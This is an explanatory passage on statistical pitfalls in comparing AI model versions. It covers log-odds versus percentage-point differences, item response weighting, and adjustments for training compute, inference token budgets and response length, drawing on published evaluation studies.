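| Easy tasks | 99% | 95% | +4 | +1.65 |
| Hard tasks | 30% | 36% | −6 | −0.27 |
| Average of the two differences | | | −1 | +0.69 |

The new version solves 129 tasks and the old one 131, yet the average difference in log odds favours the new version because log odds magnify differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 95% to 99% raises the odds of success more than fivefold, while going from 36% to 30% lowers them by about a quarter.

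Binette and Reiter's figures show the same disagreement. With easy and hard questions weighted equally, Llama 2 trails Mistral by 0.5 points but leads by 0.12 in average log odds.

Percentage points are the right scale for someone who wants as many tasks solved as possible. Small differences near 100% matter more when a job consists of many easy steps that must all succeed. If the steps are independent, a version that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes a 20-step job 36% of the time, and one that succeeds 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. Even then, reporting the completion rate for the whole job is clearer than reporting an average of log odds. Log odds near 100% are also unstable. If the new version had solved 98 easy tasks instead of 99, the average would have fallen from +0.69 to +0.34, and if it had solved all 100, the average would have been infinite.

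An ordinary logistic regression on version and difficulty, without their product, gives a coefficient of about −0.08 on version. It is negative because the fitted model has to match the number of tasks each version solved, as in the proof for fully crossed designs. The regression estimates one log-odds difference for both kinds of task, and it gives most of the weight to the hard tasks because a single success or failure changes the log odds much less there than where the success rate is near 100%.

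Adding the product of version and difficulty to the regression removes this protection. The regression then reproduces both log-odds differences exactly, and with difficulty centred the coefficient on version is +0.69. So two standard logistic regressions of the same balanced data give version coefficients with opposite signs. To find the difference in tasks solved, the analyst can use the second regression to predict each version's chance of success on every task, average the predictions with the target weights, and subtract. With equal weights this gives −1 point, the same as the raw difference.

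### Unequal item discrimination

The two-parameter item response model can change the sign even without an interaction between version and difficulty, because it ranks versions by scores that weight each task by its discrimination. Suppose the easy tasks in the last example have a discrimination of 2 and the hard ones 0.5. The new version solves 4 more easy tasks and 6 fewer hard ones, so its weighted lead is 2 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 5, although it solves two fewer tasks in total. The sign changes when the easy tasks' discrimination is more than 1.5 times that of the hard ones.

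Low discrimination is sometimes a good reason to give a task less weight, as when a question has a wrong answer key and so doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. But a sound question can also have low discrimination because it tests something that most of the benchmark does not. In a benchmark made up mostly of coding tasks, law questions may get little weight because the best coding models aren't the best at law, even though a law firm would want those questions to get a lot of weight.

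*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes the three-parameter model among several ranking methods. This model adds a parameter for the chance of guessing correctly, which is useful for multiple-choice questions. A correct answer to a hard question then counts for less if the AI model's estimated ability is low, because the answer is more likely to be a guess. The weights therefore depend on the ability being estimated as well as on the tasks.

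This matters more on some benchmarks than on others. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) compared 29 models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found a rank correlation of 0.857 between raw accuracy and ability estimates from a two-parameter model. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that ability and accuracy rankings agreed less on benchmarks where discrimination varied more.

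*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) gives an example of two models that both scored 83.3% but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. When models were ranked by ability instead of accuracy, 23% moved more than 10 places on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31% did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Ten places may correspond to a very small difference in accuracy if many models have similar scores. *RankLLM* (2026), which weights questions by difficulty, likewise found that rankings changed mainly among neighbouring models.

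## Training compute

A fully crossed design doesn't prevent reversals from training compute, because compute is a property of the models and not of the tasks.

Suppose an older model used 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in training and scores 50% on a benchmark, while a newer one used 10²⁵ and scores 56%. Among comparable models, scores rise by 8 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Measuring compute in powers of ten, we get

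adjusted difference = 6 − 8 × log₁₀(10) = −2 points

The −2 compares the methods behind the two models, meaning their data, architecture and training procedure. We would expect the older methods to reach 58% with ten times the compute, 2 points more than the newer methods reached. A developer choosing methods for its next large training run needs this adjusted figure, though the +6 is still the one a customer needs.

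Researchers often express this kind of result as an amount of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is 2 for an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. At 8 points per tenfold increase, a 6-point lead is equivalent to using 10^(6/8), or 5.6, times the compute. The newer model used 10 times as much, so its gain is 5.6/10 = 0.56, and its methods need about 1.8 times as much compute as the older ones to reach the same score. Whenever the gain is below 1, the adjusted difference is negative.

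The adjustment can also widen a lead, if the leading model used less compute. OpenAI usually increases training compute about a hundredfold between whole-numbered generations of GPT, but GPT-5 was an exception, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. If a newer model leads by 6 points with half the compute of the older one, its adjusted lead at the same slope is 8.4 points.

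### How the slope decides the sign

The slope of 8 points per tenfold increase in compute has to be estimated from other models. The newer model leads by 6 points and used ten times the compute, so its methods are behind after adjustment if the slope is above 6. If the estimate of 8 has a standard error of 1.5, its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 11, and the adjusted difference could be anywhere from +1 to −5. The table shows how the result depends on the slope and on how much more compute the newer model used.

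| Points per tenfold increase | 5 times the compute | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +3.2 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| 6 | +1.8 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| 8 | +0.4 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10 | −1.0 | −4.0 | −7.0 |

The slope can be wrong even when its standard error is small. If the developers with the biggest budgets also have the best data, the slope of a line fitted to all developers' models includes some of the effect of better data. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds only 5 points and better data accounts for the other 3. The correct adjusted difference is then +1.

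One well-known estimate is that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions Whitfill's argument that correcting for biases such as a correlation between compute and measured efficiency could reduce that estimate about tenfold.

An analyst can avoid part of the problem by estimating the slope from a family of models that one developer trained with the same methods at several sizes. But that slope may not hold for models trained with another developer's methods.

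### When no older model reached the newer scale

Suppose all the older models used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The slope of 8 is estimated from that range, so the 58% is an extrapolation to a model that nobody trained. If the older methods would have gained only 4 points from the next tenfold increase, the adjusted difference is +2. The regression gives −2 either way, and its standard error doesn't reflect the risk that the slope changes above 10²⁴ operations, because there are no older models at that scale.

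Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models and found that the advantage of the transformer, the design current language models use, over the older LSTM depends heavily on scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimated a ratio of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their figures for modern models are extrapolations. The post-2017 transformer improvements they tested gave about the same advantage at every scale.

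When one version's advantage over another grows with compute, version and compute interact, so the difference between the versions at equal compute depends on how much compute is used. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. *Mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might save 10% at 10²⁰ operations but be four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The cheapest way to create overlap is to train a small model with the newer methods, which gives a fair comparison at the small scale but may understate what the methods do at the large one.

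When a method's advantage depends on scale, larger compute budgets can also be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the methods they studied were 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. Two changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. So if budgets had risen after 2017 but nobody had invented anything, comparing new models with LSTMs would still show steady progress, while comparing them with earlier transformers would show none.

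### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models, which are language models that have not yet had any fine-tuning for chat or instructions. The models range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Each one is a single data point, and version is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones. The regression is

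accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × version + error

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, and C is compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The coefficient θ is the adjusted difference. Below the threshold c, accuracy stays at r. Above it, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The formula includes a threshold because some models are too small to do better than chance. On MMLU, that was true of every model in the Pythia family from 2022, so a line fitted to those models alone would have a slope of about zero.

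The older and newer models in this study overlap well in training compute. The compute formula gives a range of about 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 8.4 × 10²³ operations for the older listed models and 7.2 × 10²¹ to 7.2 × 10²³ for the newer ones, so every newer model has older models both above and below it in compute.

At equal compute, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. Both differences were statistically significant, with standard errors clustered by model family.

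A possible reason is that, from late 2023, some developers reported adding instructions and question-answering material to the pretraining data, or choosing the data by testing on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this *training on the test task*. This differs from leaking the test, because developers can train a model to answer multiple-choice questions without showing it any from MMLU.

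Nobody outside the developers knows how much of this practice each model had, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same additional practice before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and the gap between them at equal compute shrank to about 0.5 points on each benchmark, which is not significant.

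The newer models' advantage disappeared but did not reverse. An appendix gives the MMLU estimate as −0.5 points, or +0.5 if the newer models, but not the older ones, get the best of five learning rates (a setting that controls how much each training step changes the model). Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, so they are not evidence that the newer methods are worse.

### Testing the explanation

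Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tried to produce the gap themselves. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the task data and compared them with the originals. They also changed the format of two benchmarks on which newer models had no significant lead, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag. These benchmarks usually test which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The new format listed the answers as options A to D, as MMLU does.

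| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap at equal compute | Gap after the same fine-tuning for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without task practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, options listed | ARC | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| | HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last column shows only the size of each gap, and none is significant. Task training alone produced a gap like the one between older and newer models, and further task training for all the models removed it.

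The change of format is the more informative experiment because the questions stayed the same. If newer models had memorised them, they should have led in both formats. The reverse change, removing the answer options from MMLU, cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to an insignificant 0.8. Most of their advantage on MMLU therefore seems to come from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than greater knowledge.

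Moving the cutoff date to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results, as did dividing the models by language. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and this lead also disappeared after the shared fine-tuning. The two ways of dividing the models overlap a lot, so the language result is only partly independent evidence. Individual models also changed rank on MMLU, by an average of 4.8 places out of 56 and by 16 in one case.

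Fine-tuning on the same data reduced the gap on all five newer benchmarks, but a significant lead remained on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (3.6 points before fine-tuning and 2.4 after), and on the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark (1.6 before and 1.3 after). One possible reason for the remaining lead on MMLU-Pro is that it has ten options per question, while the fine-tuning questions mostly had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

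### What the fine-tuning adjustment assumes

Training on the test task is a mediator in the paper's causal diagram, although the title implies it is a confounder. A model's date affects its compute and how much it trains on the test task, compute may also affect the amount of that training, and all three affect accuracy. The shared fine-tuning is meant to give every model the same amount of training on the test task. This is stronger than adjusting for the amount in a regression, and it was the only option here because nobody had measured the amount.

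This works only if the benefit of training on the task levels off and the fine-tuning is enough to reach that point. Otherwise, a model that had already trained on the task would still be ahead. The older models did catch up, which is some evidence that the benefit levels off. Training on the task after pretraining must also have much the same effect as training on it during pretraining. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell older and newer models apart by their compute and accuracy. It was right 65% of the time with MMLU scores and 74% with GSM8K scores, but only 52–53% after the older models had been fine-tuned on the task, which is close to guessing.

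A further regression splits the newer models' advantage into two parts, assuming that effects are linear except for bends in the effect of compute. The part that comes through task practice is 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The rest is −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The 95% interval for the GSM8K figure runs from about −6 to +6 points, so the newer methods could have an advantage or disadvantage of several points that 56 models are too few to detect.

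Most users of base models fine-tune them for their own task, and they can expect little benefit from a newer model at equal compute. The newer model's advantage of 7 or 19 points applies when it is used without fine-tuning. On GSM8K, it is debatable whether the comparison should remove the effect of practice, since a model that has practised mathematics may be better at mathematics.

### Adjusting for size and general ability

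Some studies adjust for parameter count because compute is unknown, which can give a very different result. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, but it trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, so the two used similar amounts of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the two models perform about equally well. Adjusting for compute would therefore put neither model ahead, while adjusting for parameter count would put Llama 3 8B far ahead.

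Hardy and colleagues adjust for size in this sense in their study of over 4,000 leaderboard models. Their regression also includes each model's contributor and its type of post-training (the training after pretraining). It divides ability into a general factor that affects results on all six benchmarks and a specific factor for each benchmark.

The models' ranking by the general factor had a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.66 with their leaderboard ranking, so about 17% of all pairs of models switched order. Around 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

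These swaps are not sign reversals at equal size, because the general factor still includes whatever a model gained by being large. The new ranking also weights the questions differently, and the regression pulls each estimate towards what the model's size, contributor and post-training predict. The result does show that the order of the best models on a leaderboard is fragile, as we'd expect when their scores are close.

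The general factor also changes the meaning of the other coefficients. Suppose a tenfold increase in size improves general ability enough to add 10 points on a typical benchmark, but scores on one benchmark rise by only 8. The coefficient of size on that benchmark's specific factor will then be negative, even though larger models score higher on the benchmark. General ability is a mediator between size and score, so once it is in the regression, the coefficient of size only describes whether a benchmark improves more or less than general ability predicts. If the general factor were the average of the six benchmarks, the six specific coefficients would add up to zero, so some would be negative even if every score rose with size.

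Hardy and colleagues report in their text a small but significant negative relationship between model size and the factor for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in the form of stories. They suggest that techniques that improve instruction following may harm this kind of reasoning. However, their results table lists the size coefficient as +0.04, with a reliability of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their definition of reliability, the coefficient's typical variation is about 0.15, nearly four times its size. The sign is therefore unknown, and the result does not support citing MuSR as a benchmark on which larger models do worse.

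A tenfold increase in size raises the general factor by 1.05. Even if the true coefficient for the MuSR-specific factor were −0.04, larger models would do worse on a MuSR question only if that factor mattered more than 26 times as much to the question as the general one. The suggestion about instruction-following is based on a different coefficient. Models that use a chat template score 1.82 higher on the specific factor for instruction-following and 1.03 lower on the one for MuSR, but the reliability of the MuSR figure is only 0.47.

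### Separating better methods from more compute

The largest recent attempt to separate the two is Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression predicts the log odds of a correct answer from the logarithm of compute, the release period and the developer.

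A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log odds of a correct answer. Progress shared by the whole field between the first period and the last had the same effect as 7.5 times the compute, which adds about 0.69 to the log odds and so doubles the odds. Over the same time, the compute of the top-scoring models rose about 5,000-fold, which multiplies the odds by about 19 at the same slope. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that its growth alone could explain the whole improvement there.

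A model's raw and adjusted leads can differ. GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, scored far higher than Llama 2 70B, the best of the first. But GPT-4.5 was less efficient compared with OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was compared with Meta's, so this relative efficiency contributes negatively to GPT-4.5's lead.

Developers also differ at equal compute. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. Some of this difference may come from training on the test task, which the regression doesn't measure, and some from teacher models, which are larger models whose output a developer uses as training data. The formula for compute counts only the model's own training, so a model whose teacher took a lot of compute to train looks more efficient than it is.

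Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a fixed score of 15%, corrected for guessing. The compute that model needed fell 50-fold, much more than the 7.5-fold gain from the regression. The regression estimates the progress of a typical model, while the smallest model to reach the score is by definition unusually efficient and may also be unusually well prepared for the benchmark.

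Estimates of how fast methods improve vary even more widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds a range of about 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year and attributes it mainly to a lack of good data. An analyst who has to adjust for compute should therefore take the slope from models as similar as possible to those being compared, rather than from a general figure for the field.

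### Errors in compute estimates

Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates for the company's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes post-training. A reply to that post points out that the largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models, so readers can't use it to correct the estimate for any particular one.

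An error of this kind is easily large enough to change the sign of the adjusted difference. Suppose the compute estimate for the newer model in the first example was twice the true figure. The newer model then used 5 times as much compute as the older model, not 10, and the correct adjusted difference is 6 − 8 × log₁₀(5) = +0.4 instead of −2. Any overestimate by a factor of more than 1.8 would also reverse the sign.

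Only the ratio between the two models' compute matters, so if outsiders overestimated the compute of two Claude models by the same factor, the comparison between them would still be right. The comparison is more likely to be wrong when one model's compute is an outsider's guess and the other's developer has published its parameters and training tokens.

Errors can also go the other way. The usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens covers only pretraining. If the newer model had a long phase of reinforcement learning that doubled its total compute, it used 20 times as much as the older one and the adjusted difference is −4.4. The number of tokens a model uses while answering is a separate covariate and doesn't belong in this total. Random errors in compute estimates across many models usually make the slope too shallow, which leaves some of the effect of compute in the coefficient on version.

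These errors may help explain a disagreement about what drives progress. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, whereas Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the progress at the frontier to compute. The data used by Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025, so both could be right about different periods. But for a given slope, overestimating a frontier model's compute also means attributing too much of its performance to compute and too little to its methods, and Kaplan has access to Anthropic's true compute figures.

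## Inference compute and response length

A model also uses compute whenever it answers. The evaluator sets the token budget, but the number of tokens a model uses and the length of its answer depend on the version. If the new version had a larger budget, rerunning the test with equal budgets makes the comparison fair, but a difference in tokens used is harder to deal with.

### Adjusting for tokens used

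Token count is both a mediator and an indicator of difficulty. A regression fits one coefficient for both roles, so adjusting for token count can move the estimated difference between models in either direction.

In this invented example, both versions attempt the same 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, and each version uses the same number of tokens on every task of a given difficulty.

| | New version | Old version |
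|---|---|---|
| Tokens per easy task | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens per hard task | 35,000 | 30,000 |
| Easy tasks solved | 82% | 80% |
| Hard tasks solved | 42% | 40% |
| All tasks solved | 62% | 60% |

The raw difference is +2 points. Within each version, the runs that use 20,000 more tokens succeed 40 points less often, because they are on the hard tasks. The regression coefficient on tokens is therefore −2 points per 1,000. The new version uses 5,000 more tokens per task, so the adjusted difference is 2 − (−2 × 5) = +12 points.

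Now suppose the testers vary the token budget on these same tasks and find that each extra 1,000 tokens adds 1 point to either version's score. The new version's extra 5,000 tokens then account for 5 points, so with equal tokens it would score 3 points lower than the old version. The adjustment moved the estimate from +2 to +12, but the correct value was −3. If all the tasks had been equally hard and token use had varied for unrelated reasons, the coefficient would have been +1 and the regression would have given −3.

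Adding difficulty to the regression doesn't help in this example, because version and difficulty together determine the number of tokens exactly. In real logs, runs on the same task vary in length, but some are long because the model got stuck, so the coefficient on tokens can be negative even within a single task.

### Matching budgets

Giving both versions the same budget avoids this problem, because a budget set in advance doesn't depend on how hard the task is for the model. The evaluator still has to choose the budget, and which version scores higher may depend on that choice.

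McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Their main experiment was fully crossed and covered three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reused earlier results from ten models on Cyber CTFs, a set of 71 hacking tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens, and from five models on The Last Ones, a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a budget of 100 million tokens.

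Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and, in the main experiment, five more times without feedback. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary.

A single run with a large budget also gives the result for every smaller budget. If a model first solves a task after 3 million tokens, the run counts as a success at budgets of at least that size and a failure at smaller ones. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may not hold if it is told its budget and adjusts its token use to fit.

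| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
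| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The figures after ± appear to be standard deviations between models. If so, a model whose gain on FrontierMath is one standard deviation below average would improve by about 1 point with the larger budget, and a model whose gain is one standard deviation above average would improve by about 23. If the first model led by 20 points at the usual budget, it would fall behind at the larger one. The gains on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench are too small to change any but the closest comparisons.

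McFadyen and colleagues' summary statistics imply that some pairs of models changed places as the budget grew, though they don't report any such pair. They give Kendall rank correlations of a model's release date with the budget at which its success rate first passes 5%, and with its success rate at the largest budget. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs in which the two quantities have the same order, minus the number in which they don't, divided by the total number of pairs, which is 15 for six models.

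On FrontierMath the two correlations are −0.333 and 0.867. This means the newer model needed a larger budget to pass 5% in 5 of the 15 pairs, but was ahead at the largest budget in 14. So in at least 4 pairs, the older model was ahead at a small budget and behind at the largest. The same calculation gives at least 3 such pairs on TerminalBench and 2 on Humanity's Last Exam. The older model's early lead may have been only a few runs, and these correlations don't show at which budgets the order changed.

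Two versions can also have the same total budget but face different conditions. When McFadyen and colleagues split the largest budget into ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long run. Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where further attempts after the first answer added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't told. Testers therefore have to match the number of runs and submissions and the feedback, as well as the tokens.

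Readers can seldom check this from published scores. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 gave no token limit. They recommend comparing generations of models under one protocol across a wide range of budgets, and reporting the score at each budget instead of a single number.

### Newer models and harder tasks

McFadyen and colleagues used regressions to find the sources of the newer models' gains. They measured *reach*, which is whether a model solves a task in at least two runs. For the tasks a model reaches, they also measured its *reliability*, the share of its runs that succeed, and the number of output tokens in its successful runs. Each regression contains release date, task difficulty and their product. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest at average difficulty. I converted only the token coefficients, which are base-10 logarithms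 in the original.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Tokens per solved task | Tokens, tasks all models solved | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | +48.8 | −75% | −60% | +21.8 |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | −33% | −39% | +14.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | −19% | −22% | +10.2 |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | −32% (not significant) | too few tasks | +60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +7% (not significant) | −7% (not significant) | +22.3 |
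| HealthBench Hard | +9.7 | −49% | −37% | +0.9 (not significant) |

The coefficients on the product of release date and difficulty are easy to misread because the difficulty variable is the typical success rate of the models on a task, so a higher value means an easier task. On Cyber CTFs the coefficient for reach is −0.76. For tasks with a success rate 20 points below average, the newest model's advantage in reach is 48.8 + 0.2 × 76 = 64 points. A reader who took higher values to mean harder tasks would wrongly conclude that the newer models had improved most on the easy ones.

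The paper's appendix wrongly interprets a positive coefficient in the token regression as larger savings on easier tasks. Savings are negative numbers in this regression, so a positive coefficient means they get smaller as tasks get easier. The coefficient on Cyber CTFs is +0.77, so the newer models saved the most tokens on the hard tasks. The column for tasks that all models solved fits this reading, because on Cyber CTFs those tasks are all at the easiest level and the saving is 60% instead of 75%.

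That column checks for selection on solved tasks, which can make a newer model look wasteful because it solves harder tasks. The check keeps 27 of 71 tasks on Cyber CTFs, 50 of 86 on TerminalBench, 71 of 100 on SWE-Bench Pro, 39 of 100 on Humanity's Last Exam and 22 of 100 on HealthBench. All four significant token savings remain. The estimate for Humanity's Last Exam changes sign, but neither value is distinguishable from zero. Some selection remains because the token counts include only successful runs, so a version that succeeds only when it finds the answer quickly would still look efficient.

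### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Response length raises a similar problem when the score is a preference between two answers. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a language model as a judge to compare each tested model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In 2024 both the judge and the baseline were versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge favored long answers so strongly that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

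Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They treated length as an unwanted mediator and fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

log odds of winning = model + length + instruction

The model term is the tested model's general advantage or disadvantage against the baseline. The length term is a coefficient multiplied by tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation). The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so making a very long answer even longer has little effect. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Dubois and colleagues estimated each instruction's difficulty using all the models together, and estimated the other coefficients separately for each model.

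The adjusted win rate is the average predicted chance of winning across all instructions when the length term is set to zero, meaning that the model's answer is as long as the baseline's. The choice of zero point matters because each model has its own length coefficient, just as it matters when centring a variable in an interaction.

The adjustment reversed the order of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues also tested both models with instructions to be concise or detailed:

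| Instruction | Mixtral, raw | GPT-4, raw | Mixtral, adjusted | GPT-4, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 13.7% | 9.4% | 23.0% | 21.6% |
| None | 18.3% | 15.8% | 23.7% | 30.2% |
| Detailed | 24.6% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |

With no extra instruction, Mixtral leads GPT-4 by 2.5 points before adjusting for length and trails by 6.5 after. GPT-4's answers averaged 1,140 characters, against 2,049 for the baseline, so its adjusted win rate of 30.2% is a prediction for answers nearly twice as long as the ones it wrote. But when both models are told to be concise, Mixtral stays ahead after adjustment. GPT-4's adjusted win rate ranges from 21.6% to 33.8% across instructions, which suggests that the adjustment doesn't remove the whole effect of length, or that GPT-4 leaves out useful content when asked to be brief.

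The best evidence for the adjustment comes from human votes. Across 38 models, it raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value for the increase was 0.07. Chatbot Arena did not adjust its ranking for length at the time, so the improvement suggests that length affected the judge's choices more than people's, and that the adjustment corrected some of this error. It doesn't show that people are wrong to prefer longer answers.

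### When the adjustment removes too much

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared the adjustment with a different method. They had GPT-4 Turbo write reference answers in five ranges of length, from under 200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each tested answer with a reference in the same range. They also asked 25 people who work with language models to judge the answers. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's win rates with three instructions, one of which aims to improve quality by asking for a detailed, relevant and logical response.

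| Instruction | Judge, raw | Judge, length-adjusted | Judge, matched references | People, original references | People, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Quality-enhancing | 70.2% | 49.4% | 57.8% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

People preferred the answers written with the quality-enhancing instruction 58.9% of the time when the references were of similar length. If the 805 comparisons were independent, the standard error of that figure is about 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain why it is above 50%. The length-adjusted win rate is 49.4%, which on its own suggests that the instruction only made the answers longer.

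Hu and colleagues criticise the adjusted win rate for being 17 points below people's preference against the original references. That comparison is unfair because the adjustment is meant to remove part of that preference. Matched references are a better test, and with them the gap is 9.5 points. That gap isn't mainly due to disagreement between people and the judge, because the judge itself gives 57.8% with matched references.

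The two methods also evaluate answers at different lengths. The adjusted figure is a prediction for answers as long as the original references, which averaged 364 words. The matched figure compares answers at the lengths the model produced. If an instruction to give detail helps in long answers but makes no difference in short ones, both figures could be right.

The matched figure may also be too high. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the references to a required length, and it may have padded some. When it had to write 800–1,000 words, its raw win rate was 67.0%, compared with 71.2% for 600–800 words. If padding makes a reference easier to beat, some of the 58.9% is due to weaker references. Matching also compares models with different answer lengths against different references, so their win rates are not directly comparable.

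The 66.7% is the relevant figure for a user who wants the best answer and doesn't mind reading more. The 58.9% is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the instruction improves long answers. The 49.4% would be useful to someone with space for only 364 words, if the regression's prediction could be trusted at that length.

### Overlap and answers written to length

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* why we often can't estimate from the data how a model would do at the baseline's length. The estimate requires some answers by that model of about that length. If all its answers are longer, the regression has to extrapolate, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

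D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that poor overlap affected one of their own results. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B in several ways and tested them on AlpacaEval and MixEval-Hard, which uses questions with known answers. One copy, trained to imitate a stronger model, wrote answers 1,883 characters longer on average than the original model's. It gained 7.0 points in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval but at most 2.5 points on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard. Another copy, trained on small corrections to its own answers, gained 5.1 points on AlpacaEval and 7.7 on MixEval-Hard. The two benchmarks therefore rank the copies in opposite orders, although the gap was smaller on the August version of MixEval-Hard, where the best gains were about 5 points for the first copy and 6 for the second. Poor overlap could explain the reversal, but so could the difference in what the benchmarks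 measure, and the researchers didn't test which it was.

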